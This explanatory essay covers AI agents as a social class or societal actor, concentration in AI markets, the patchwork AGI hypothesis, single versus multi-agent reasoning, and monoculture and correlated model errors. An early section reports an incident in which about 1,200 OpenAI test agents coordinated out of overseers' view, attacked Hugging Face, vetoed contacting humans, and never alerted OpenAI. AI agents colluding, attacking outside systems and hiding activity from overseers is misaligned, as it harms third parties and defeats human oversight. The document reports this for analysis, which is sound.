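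The agents' convention may have come partly from training and partly from their interactions. Llama 3.1 agents kept a letter that had just worked 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time, a habit they could easily have learned in training. But which letter the group chose depended on the games they played, not on training, so agents can develop a convention that nobody designed. Every agent gained by following this convention, however, whereas norms such as refusing to cross a picket line matter because they hold even when someone would gain by breaking them.

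### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents did act together, somewhat to their own detriment. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very difficult cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them made contact with each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* summarises what OpenAI and an outside team from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found about how the group worked.

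The group had a division of labour. One agent started the collaboration and, as its computing budget ran down, handed its work to a successor with a larger remaining budget. The successor assigned jobs to the others, and the group developed its own management rules. An agent that proposed contacting a real person dropped the idea when another vetoed it. Only a handful of the about 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and the investigators found none that alerted it.

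Some agents also risked their chance of passing the test to help the rest. The group recruited agents near the end of their runs for experiments that might end those runs early, and told one that its sacrifice could "save hundreds". This resembles Marx's workers paying for their unions out of their wages, except that the workers gave up money they needed, while one of the agents reasoned that it had little to lose because its utility was probably near zero already.

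The incident is a clearer case of collective action than anything on Moltbook, but it does not show that the agents formed a class. They had a common interest because OpenAI had given them all the same test, and that interest would have ended with the test. In Weber's terms, they were closer to a party, an organisation with a purpose. They all worked for one company, so the case is little evidence of whether a patient's agent and an insurer's agent would ever side with each other against the patient. Rival sellers' agents might collude on prices, but they could do that for their owners' profit, without any loyalty to other agents.

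The contrast with Moltbook suggests that sharing a task does more to make agents cooperate than contact alone. This is only a hypothesis, because OpenAI's agents were probably also more capable than many of those on Moltbook. The account of the incident may also change, since the outside team had six days, examined a narrow slice of the records and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes.

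### A societal actor or an instrument

AI might be a force in society without being a class. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They say this status is based on function and does not depend on whether AI is conscious or deserves rights. The law already treats a company as an actor without supposing that it has feelings.

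AI systems screen job applicants, decide on loans, select the information people see and trade shares, often with little human involvement. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that a system which makes consequential decisions, coordinates activity on a large scale and shapes people's choices has power of its own. In their view, existing law doesn't recognise this power because it classifies AI by analogy with older things. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats AI as part product, part infrastructure and part intermediary. They conclude that governments should fit AI into a system of checks and balances between all four actors.

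The opposing view is that agents are instruments of their owners. When a model rejects a loan application, the bank chose the model, set the threshold and keeps the profit, so the bank holds the power. On this view agents, like looms, are equipment of production and cannot be a class. The relevant classes are the people who own the agents and the people who have to compete with them. This fits the legal tradition, described earlier, in which the only question is how to divide rights and duties among humans.

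The disagreement depends on how power is defined. *Sociology 250*, a set of university course notes, quotes Weber's definition of power as the chance to realise one's own will in a communal action, even against resistance. If power requires a will, the loan model has no power, because it only carries out the bank's will. A broader definition, which counts any effect on what happens to people, would give the model a good deal of power, but it would also give power to a badly designed road junction. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues need a definition between these two, and their best candidates for machines with power are systems whose conduct nobody chose.

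The Hugging Face incident is one such case. OpenAI supplied the goal, which fits the instrument view, but it did not choose the hierarchy, the management rules or the target. "Instrument" therefore describes the group's behavior poorly. Treating the agents as instruments may still be the right basis for liability, since OpenAI created them and could switch them off.

Even if AI systems are actors, it does not follow that they form a class. States are actors, and they regularly go to war with one another. An AI system can have great influence over loans or news without sharing an interest with any other system.

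Ownership could change this. If AIs ran companies, as Arbel and colleagues propose, they would hold money that they could earn and lose, which would give them a market position in Weber's sense. They would also share an interest in the tax and property law that applied to all AI-run companies, whichever human they had originally worked for.

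## What pushes AI towards one system and what pushes it towards many

No government or company has decided whether people will share one AI system or have agents of their own. The outcome depends mostly on what models cost to build and run, whether a company that gets ahead stays ahead, and how easily others can copy or replace its work.

### The cost of training

Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model and $0.001 to produce each answer, and people want a trillion answers. A single provider spreads the training cost over all of them, which adds $0.001 to each, so its average cost is $0.002. If four equal providers each train a model, each spreads the training cost over only 250 billion answers, which adds $0.004 to each and raises the average cost to $0.005. If one of the four won customers from the others, its average cost would fall, so it could charge less and win more customers.

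*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that real AI companies have roughly this cost structure. Training is a large fixed cost, adapting the model to a particular use is a smaller one, and each answer costs little. The paper cites an estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and another that spending on computing for the most advanced systems has grown about threefold a year. Companies keep spending because models improve predictably with more computing, a pattern described by scaling laws. One model can also check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a company can enter many markets without paying to train another.

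A single provider's cost advantage shrinks as the market grows if training costs stay the same. If people wanted 100 trillion answers and training still cost $1 billion, the average cost per answer would be $0.00101 with one provider and $0.00104 with four, a difference few customers would notice. The cost argument for a single provider therefore depends on whether training costs grow faster than sales. At $0.005 an answer, a trillion answers leave $4 billion after running costs, enough to train four models. If training costs triple every year while that $4 billion only doubles, the market can support two providers after one year and one after two. If both triple, it can still support four. Korinek and Vipra see a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several, but they think it unclear whether investment needs or expected profits will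 rise faster.

The argument is somewhat weaker for agents. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, notes that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots, which raises the cost of running a model relative to the cost of training it. If each answer in the example cost $0.01 to produce, the average cost would be 27% higher with four providers than with one, rather than 150% higher.

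### Learning from use

Many online platforms went through years of competition and heavy losses before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra ask whether AI companies will follow the same pattern. Network effects, one cause of that pattern, are mostly absent in AI, since a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when a stranger joins. But in both industries, people tend to stay with a service they know.

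AI companies can also use their customers' questions and corrections as training data. This data improves the model, and a better model attracts more customers, who supply more data. Korinek and Vipra doubt that this loop is the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that the loop can favour the company that is behind if extra data quickly becomes less useful. Suppose the first million corrected answers cut a model's error rate from 10% to 5%, and the next million cut it only to 4%. Another million answers would then lower a newcomer's error rate by five percentage points but the leader's by only one.

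*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a simulation that varies the strength of this loop to find the point at which a competitive oligopoly becomes a winner-takes-all monopoly. Such a simulation can show that a strong enough loop would produce a monopoly, but it can't show how strong the loop is for actual chatbots.

### A lead that feeds on itself

AI companies also use their own models to write code and do research, so the company with the best model may build its next one faster. If further progress does not get much harder, that company's lead grows until nobody can catch up. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, and it does not depend on having customers. In 2024, they cited Google's statement that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's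 *When AI builds itself*.

Heavy use of AI is not enough to make a lead grow, however, because rivals use AI too. Suppose the leader's tools make its research 50% faster and a rival's slightly older tools make its research 45% faster. After a year, the rival is only about two and a half weeks of ordinary progress further behind. A runaway lead would require tools much better than everyone else's, which the leader could have if it kept its best model for its own researchers instead of selling access to it.

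Leads in AI capability have been short so far. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for four months since. Epoch counted 17 changes of lead after February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, as The Decoder reports in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

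This is good evidence that neither loop has yet produced a runaway lead. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a company would need to gain such a lead only once. The index also ranks models rather than companies, so some of the changes may be a company's new model overtaking its older one.

### What keeps the field divided

Most work does not need the most capable models available, known as frontier models. A company that sorts a million invoices a month does not need a model that can prove theorems, and will often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect demand for cheaper models to sustain many kinds of specialised agents, with programs called routers sending each task to a suitable one. They think specialists would remain slightly cheaper even if the price of frontier models fell a lot.

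That last step is doubtful. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. As general models become cheaper, the money a customer saves by using a specialist model may no longer cover the cost of finding, testing and maintaining it. A cheap model can also be a smaller one from the same company, so the use of many models doesn't guarantee that many companies operate them.

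Dispersed knowledge is a better reason to expect many agents. A manufacturer has records of its machines, suppliers and faulty products that no AI company has, and it may not want to share them. As Korinek and Vipra note, the manufacturer can adapt a general model to those records. But a competitor can adapt the same model to its own records, so dispersed knowledge favours many data stores and many agents, but not many sets of weights.

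National rivalry works against a single worldwide provider. The OECD warns that a country that depends on foreign AI is exposed to price rises, interruptions and export controls. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. A model seven months behind is good enough for many uses, so China would probably keep its own providers even if one company took over the American market. Few other countries could do the same, because almost all leading models come from these two. Rivalry alone may therefore lead to two systems rather than many.

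Open weights, which anyone can download and run, spread control more widely. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, so the gap has not obviously narrowed. In Epoch's review of 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind on several measures. Test scores can overstate a model's ability, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues also judge the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

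Open models limit what a dominant company can charge, because customers can switch to a free model that is a few months older. They don't necessarily add variety, since a thousand operators may download the same weights. Someone also has to pay to train them. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising, and that it started giving them away when its first model was too weak to compete in any other way. A company in that position might stop releasing free models once it caught up.

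### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues take the case for specialised agents further. Like Drexler in his services model, they expect general ability to come from many limited systems working together. The argument for this patchwork hypothesis, which they published in December 2025, has three premises:

1. Agents have uneven skills, and what one lacks another often has.
2. Agents can find one another and hand over work at little cost.
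3. Handing over work is often cheaper than using one extremely capable agent for everything.

If all three hold, a network could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before any single agent does.

The first premise fits current models, which can reason at the level of a doctoral student and then make a mistake on something easy. Agents also differ because of the software around the model. Developers usually build it for one kind of work, such as reading company filings, and this can make the agent worse at others. But single agents have improved quickly. Tomašev and colleagues cited measurements in which most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a person. In 2026, METR, which made those measurements, estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon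 at 16 hours or more. If single agents continue to improve at this rate, one of them might become general before any network does.

The second premise depends on common standards for how agents communicate. Tomašev and colleagues compare the spread of agents with that of electricity and information technology, when firms spent heavily on reorganising before their measured productivity rose. If agents remain expensive to connect, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later. If standards make connecting them almost free, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards.

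The network's agents might form a group agent, a collective that holds goals and acts on them as a unit, as a company does. Or they might be more like traders in a financial market, each following their own interests while prices combine what they know. The network might not need a coordinator, since agents could buy skills from one another. It could also include people. If the agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

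### Why nobody might notice

A company that builds a single general system can test it before release. No company could test a whole network of agents in the same way, because the network has no release date and its agents belong to different companies.

A network of agents might gain general ability slowly, as agents with new skills join, or suddenly, when someone introduces a program that is better at dividing up work. Suppose a network has agents that can design a drug trial, recruit patients and analyse the results, but its coordinating program repeatedly fails to keep track of the whole trial. With a better coordinator, the network could run the trial the next day without any change to the other agents.

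Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents complete, and how often new collaborations lead to new abilities. They would also look for "intelligence cores", stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. If the change is continuous, observers may have to watch the trend instead of waiting for the network to cross a threshold.

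These measures would be hard to apply. A monitor would need to see messages between agents of competing companies, and those companies have reasons to keep the messages private. Someone would also have to decide how much human help is allowed, because people and agents together can already do everything people can do. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem and answer it by asking who sets the objectives, but that may be unclear in practice. If an agent proposes a plan and a busy manager approves it without reading it, either could be said to have set the goal.

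The hypothesis is a plausible claim about what could come first, but the three premises don't establish that it will. The concern behind it has more support. Tests of one agent at a time might not have predicted that hundreds of OpenAI's agents would join in attacking Hugging Face.

### One agent against several

If teams of agents generally reasoned better than single agents, that would also push AI towards many systems. Many comparisons appear to show that they do, but the teams often use more computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

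One argument for a single agent rests on the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team's agents produce from C and pass along. Then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much information one variable gives about another. The messages therefore cannot contain more information about the answer than C does. A single agent could always write the same messages to itself and continue from there, so its best possible error rate is no higher than the team's.

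This guarantee assumes that the agent makes full use of what it reads, but real models miss things in long or cluttered texts. An agent that reads a 300-page file might overlook a sentence on page 170 that one of three agents, with 100 pages each, would find. The theorem does not establish whether a careless reading of everything is better than good summaries of the parts. Tran and Kiela therefore predicted that teams would catch up as the single agent used its material less well.

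Tran and Kiela tested four models, two of them versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, on questions that require several linked facts. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team. In one, agents worked through a plan step by step. In another, two agents debated by answering separately and then criticising each other. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered an average of 39.0% of questions correctly, the debaters 38.0% and the step-by-step team 37.6%. With 100 tokens, the debaters scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because so small a budget allowed no useful reasoning. They report that the single agent was the best, or statistically tied with the best, at every larger budget.

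Some individual comparisons were exceptions. On one set of questions with a 500-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% alone and 66% in either of those two teams. However, Gemini did not follow its budget reliably. A single agent tended to stop thinking well before the limit, while teams called the model several times and so produced more thinking in total. The teams' advantage may therefore have come from extra computation.

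The study gives good reason to doubt that splitting up a task helps in itself. It is less relevant to the patchwork hypothesis, in which agents have different tools and information, because the theorem applies only if all the team's information comes from C. When a patient's agent queries an insurer's agent about a policy, the reply contains information the patient's agent did not have, so the inequality no longer rules out an advantage for the pair. Equal token budgets also do not mean equal prices, since a team of cheap models may cost less than one expensive model that uses the same number of tokens.

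The study also does not test the kind of team that Singer and Garzino Demo recommend. They rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page's result that a diverse group can be expected to outperform a group of experts on a sufficiently hard problem, because the diverse group's members get stuck in different places. They also want some members to be cautious and others speculative, since one investigator can rarely be both. Tran and Kiela's teams consisted of copies of one model, and even in the team with a designated sceptic, the members differed only in their instructions. The teams answered short factual questions, a task far from scientific discovery.

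A network of agents can hold the knowledge a task needs but be unable to use it, because the agents may combine their information badly. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) tested this with markets in which AI agents traded a security whose true value depended on information spread among them. The markets scored 0.73 when the information was hard to combine and 0.5, which is no better than guessing, when it was very hard. More intelligent agents did not improve the typical market, but they helped to prevent the few cases in which the price was completely wrong.

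### A few models and very many agents

These forces act on different parts of a deployment. Training costs limit the number of competitive models, and habit keeps users with a few operators. People and companies have reason to keep separate data stores because their records are private, and to want separate agents because their interests conflict. The likely result is a mixture of shared and separate parts, which the figures from 2023 to 2026 already show.

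| Part of the system | How many | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips | One company, Nvidia, with about 90% of the market | 2023 |
| Cloud computing | Three companies with 74% of the market | 2023 |
| Developers with the best model at some price | 8 | April 2026 |
| Developers of language models | 47 | April 2026 |
| Active language models | 453 | April 2026 |
| Agents | Tens of thousands in a single OpenAI test | July 2026 |

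These figures come from the OECD, except for the last row. In January 2024 the model market had 9 developers and 22 models, and it has become much more crowded since then. The OECD still calls it highly oligopolistic, and many of the companies depend on the same suppliers of chips and computing. A total for all agents would mean little, because an operator can start or delete thousands in seconds.

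Usage is probably more concentrated than capability. The leader on a capability index changes every seven weeks, but that clearly does not mean customers switch as often. At the end of 2023, products built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models had 69% of the market for generative AI, 39% through OpenAI and 30% through Microsoft. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, yet Korinek and Vipra still saw OpenAI well ahead in users and revenue. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The OECD finds current market shares difficult to obtain, so it is hard to say how far rivals have caught up.

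Agents could make it easier for customers to switch between AI providers, since a router can send each request to whichever model is cheapest that day. But they could also make switching harder, because an agent that has stored years of notes about its owner's health, work and family is harder to replace than a chatbot, unless the owner can take the notes to another company.

Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab expects both very many agents and very few owners. *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Walsh's account of his talk, reports that he compares AI today to the mainframe era and predicts a move to something like personal computers, with billions or trillions of agents. Everyone might have five or ten, and every city, car and fridge would have some too. Yet he thinks nine out of ten paths lead to agents under corporate control. Raskar runs a project that promotes open standards for agents,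 so he has a stake in this warning, and "nine out of ten" is a guess. His comparison with phones is still useful, because billions of people own one but have only two incompatible operating systems to choose from. If the companies that run the models also control how agents identify and contact one another, a person could own ten agents and have almost no choice about who operates them.

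## What happens when everyone relies on the same model

If a few models run most of the world's agents, many decisions that look separate will come from the same model. A job applicant could apply to twenty companies and have the same model screen every application. Computer scientists call this a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop. The term means that one algorithm makes every decision of a certain kind, while in a polyculture different algorithms make them.

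Critics of monoculture claim that it lowers the average quality of decisions, shuts out the same people everywhere, and makes failures coincide. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. For instance, a shared model that judged applicants perfectly would reject the same people everywhere without making any bad decisions.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

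Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm in ordinary conditions, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. The comparison with crops misses this kind of harm because it suggests that monoculture is harmful only when something unexpected happens, such as a new plant disease.

Their model has two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which neither firm can see. Each firm can have its own manager rank the candidates or use an algorithm available to both firms. The two managers are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The algorithm is more accurate than either manager, but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked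 candidate on its own list who is still available.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's manager independently ranks the best candidate last 30% of the time and otherwise ranks all three correctly. The algorithm makes the same mistake only 10% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, both miss the best candidate in 10% of cases. If both use their managers, they both miss her only when both managers make the mistake, which happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. The two hires are together worth 15 when one firm hires her and 5 when neither does. Their average total is therefore 14.1 with the managers and 14.0 with the algorithm.

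Each firm will still choose the algorithm. The table gives the average value of one firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its manager | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its manager | 7.05 | 6.85 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.85 | 7.00 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 7.00 instead of the 7.05 it would get if both used their managers. The total is highest, at 14.7, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its manager, but the firm using its manager would then gain by switching.

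Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem gives two conditions under which this can happen:

1. **Preference for the first position.** When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list is still worth more on average than the second candidate on that list. If π and σ are the two rankings, and π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first two candidates on π, then E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.
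2. **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second does better on average if its rival chose with a less accurate ranking, because a better candidate is more likely to be left.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of manager accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though the two firms would do better in total if both used managers.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a manager. If the rival uses this algorithm, a firm prefers its manager, because the first condition makes an independent ranking more useful than a repeat of the rival's. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a tipping point where the firm does equally well with either. By the second condition, a firm that uses its manager would do better still if its rival used a manager too, so at the tipping point both firms would be better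 off with managers. The same is true slightly beyond it, where each firm strictly prefers the algorithm. In the example, the tipping point comes when the algorithm overlooks the best candidate 12.5% of the time. From there, sharing the algorithm remains worse than using two managers until its error rate falls below 9%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem proves that a better algorithm can make hiring worse, but it doesn't show that this is common. The harmful range can be narrow, and the losses in their worked cases are small. In one case with three candidates, the algorithm lowers total value by about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Both conditions hold for three candidates if the errors follow a bell curve. But with fifteen candidates and a distribution that produces large errors more often,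 a firm may do better by copying its rival than by using an equally accurate ranking of its own.

Real managers also make some of the same mistakes. They tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, according to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which one of the model's two inventors co-wrote. If the two managers in the example overlooked the same woman more often than by chance, she would go unhired in more than 9% of cases, and the shared algorithm could easily be the better choice.

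### Whether the same people lose out everywhere

An applicant whom one company wrongly rejects can usually try another, but this may not help if the next company uses the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) used the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. They measured it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of borrowers, independent errors would lead all three to refuse the same 0.1%. If all three wrongly refuse the same 2%, the score is 20.

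Bommasani and colleagues used census and credit data to compare models trained on the same records with models trained on separate samples of that data. The models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, although the two sets of models were almost equally accurate overall. The overlap in failures was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that checked only racial averages could miss it.

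Sharing a model had less consistent effects. On a task with photographs of faces, systems built on a common model shared fewer failures than systems trained from scratch. On text tasks, systems shared the most failures when developers left the common model unchanged and trained only a small layer on top. These models were much smaller than those behind current chatbots, so the experiments are mainly of historical interest.

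Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture does not shut more people out of work. If a hundred candidates apply for ninety jobs, ten will go without however the firms rank them. An individual candidate's risk of getting no job need not change either. In their example, three candidates, A, B and C, apply to two firms that hire one person each, and Firm 1 chooses first. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and C gets no job in two of them, A-B-C and B-A-C, so C's risk is one third.

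With separate algorithms, each firm has six possible rankings, which makes 36 pairs. C misses out if Firm 1 puts A first and Firm 2 prefers B to C. Two of Firm 1's rankings put A first and three of Firm 2's put B above C, which gives six pairs. C also misses out if Firm 1 puts B first and Firm 2 prefers A to C, which gives another six. C's risk of missing out is therefore 12 out of 36, again one third.

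With two algorithms, C can miss out without coming last on either list. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A-C-B and Firm 2 ranks them B-C-A, the firms hire A and B, and C gets no job despite coming second on both lists. This helps explain the result, which may be surprising because two algorithms seem less likely to both rank C last than one algorithm is to do so.

The calculation treats every ranking as equally likely, which makes sense only if nobody knows anything about the algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan accept that knowing the algorithms' biases could change the answer. If every available algorithm put some group at the bottom, though not always the same group, a monoculture would certainly shut out one group, while employers in a polyculture might hire someone from each. But if no algorithm were that biased, only a polyculture could shut out a whole group, through an unlucky combination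 of rankings.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested for these biases by having open models from ten developers choose which of two invented applicants to invite for an interview. They varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a raw model to follow instructions and behave in certain ways.

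Post-training made the models agree much more. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. This share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten showed this shift.

Some of this agreement is desirable, because good judges will often agree that someone is unsuitable, and post-training also made the models better at matching an applicant's skills to the job. The shift against older applicants is more worrying, because using models from ten developers offers little protection if most of them have shifted the same way. The models were fairly small, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models.

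*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a mixture of models protects job applicants from being rejected by every firm. The study simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés and then interviewed the top quarter. With twenty firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. The figure would have been 75% if all the firms had used one ranking, and about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if their rankings had been independent.

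These figures do not contradict Hedden and Raghavan, because a candidate with fifteen interviews can still accept only one job. The figures do show that interviews become concentrated among fewer people, which matters if one thinks that everyone should have several chances to make a good impression.

Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) defend roughly that view in *Algorithmic Pluralism*. They borrow the legal theorist Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place people must pass through to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is more severe if it controls more people's access to more opportunities, and if nobody can get round it. They describe a society that values only warriors and chooses them by a single contest at the age of sixteen. A child whose talent the contest fails to measure has no other way to succeed. Several different tests would help that child, but if the number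 of places is fixed, someone else would miss out.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that separate algorithms would distribute these losses more evenly over time. Suppose that Firm 1 ranks the candidates A-B-C and Firm 2 ranks them C-B-A. The firms hire A and C, and B misses out. If both rankings are reversed the following year, B misses out again. A shared algorithm that reversed its ranking would leave out a different candidate in the second year. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that under polyculture, sending more applications improves a candidate's chances, which favours people with more money. These are fair objections to the view that polyculture is automatically more equal, but they do not answer Jain and colleagues' complaint about a society with only one route to success.

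Hedden and Raghavan's argument about numbers holds only if the supply of whatever people are competing for is fixed. They give film awards as an exception, since one actor can win every prize, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Medical advice seems to be a clear exception too. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that her numb hand is harmless, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result. Similarly, a bank that mistakes one customer's transfers for fraud does not have to accept another customer's in their place. The exclusion objection is therefore weak for jobs and much stronger for advice, diagnosis and fraud checks.

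### Combining many judgements into one

Hedden and Raghavan concede more to the critics on information. They agree that several independent algorithms together provide more information than one of similar quality, so a polyculture can lead to better choices. But they propose keeping that advantage by combining the algorithms into an ensemble, a single algorithm that gives every firm the same result.

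In a simulation of hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, all firms shared one estimate of each candidate's value under ordinary monoculture, each firm had its own estimate under polyculture, and all firms used the average of those separate estimates under the ensemble. The ensemble produced the best hires, with polyculture close behind and ordinary monoculture further back.

Averaging estimates reduces error because independent errors partly cancel out. In the simulation, candidates' true values had a standard deviation of 1, and a single estimate had a typical error of 0.5. The average of 25 independent estimates would have a typical error of 0.1. In a polyculture those 25 estimates exist, but each firm decides using only one of them.

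Hedden and Raghavan find the most compelling objection to monoculture to be that it may stop people from trying alternatives. Suppose that a new drug helps 70% of patients and an old one 60%, but the new drug fails its first few patients. If every hospital uses the same records and always chooses the drug that looks better, the new drug gets no more patients and so no chance to improve its record. If hospitals keep separate records, some will see better early results and continue using it. Hedden and Raghavan prove, in a simple two-option model of this kind, that separate groups are more likely to identify the better option over a long enough period. The dissenters who kept working on bacteria as a cause of ulcers played a role similar to that of the hospitals that continue using the new drug.

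A shared system could deliberately try uncertain options, but a patient usually wants the treatment that looks best now, not one that will help doctors learn. Hedden and Raghavan reply that large platforms already experiment on their users to some extent, and that people with unusual tastes or a willingness to take risks provide information for everyone else. In hiring, firms also have to try some lower-ranked candidates because they cannot all employ the same person. Even so, polyculture led to more learning than ordinary monoculture in their hiring simulation. The ensemble led to about as much learning as polyculture, and to better hires while that learning took place.

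An ensemble may be hard to build. If one firm uses a personality test and another reads applicants' social media posts, a central developer would have to collect both kinds of data. To include the knowledge of individual managers, someone would have to ask each of them about each candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. An ensemble also needs members whose errors differ, because averaging 25 copies of one estimate leaves the typical error at 0.5.

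### How often different models make the same mistake

Consider three systems that each answer 10% of questions wrongly, and a user who accepts the answer that at least two of them give. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Suppose three AI systems are each wrong in 10% of cases, and the majority answer is used. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If the systems are identical, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, so the second and third add nothing. Systems from different companies will usually be somewhere in between, depending on how much more often than chance they are wrong on the same cases.

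Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much errors overlap among three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better of two responses to a prompt, for 400 such pairs. The models were right about 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the models always fail on the same cases.

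Hossain and colleagues express the lost information as an equivalent number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ their average correlation. For the three models, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The number describes how much evidence the votes contain and does not directly predict the majority's accuracy. On a second set of 300 pairs, the majority vote was 68% accurate, slightly below the models' average of 71%. A majority vote of independent judges would have reached about 80%.

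Using models from different companies made little difference. On the first set of pairs, the correlation between leading models from different companies averaged 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The lowest correlation, 0.07, was between leading models and small open ones. But small models are also wrong more often, and a model that differs from the others helps only if it is accurate enough. A mixed panel of eleven models scored 91.5% on the first set, less than the three leading models alone, but beat them on the second set with 71.3%.

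Kim and colleagues found the same problem in a much larger group of older models. In a test of 71 models with four possible answers to each question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In another test of 349 models, where most questions had ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, their mistakes may become rarer but harder to catch by asking another model.

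Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because a question may have one tempting wrong answer that would mislead almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures two models' agreement against how strongly each question's wrong answers attract other models. This correction helps a researcher tell whether the models share a flaw or the question is misleading. It matters less to the woman with the numb hand, who is equally misled in either case if a second chatbot gives her the same wrong answer.

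A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a user would have had no way to tell which. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Weaker models probably explain part of the majority's lower accuracy, since each model had an equal vote.

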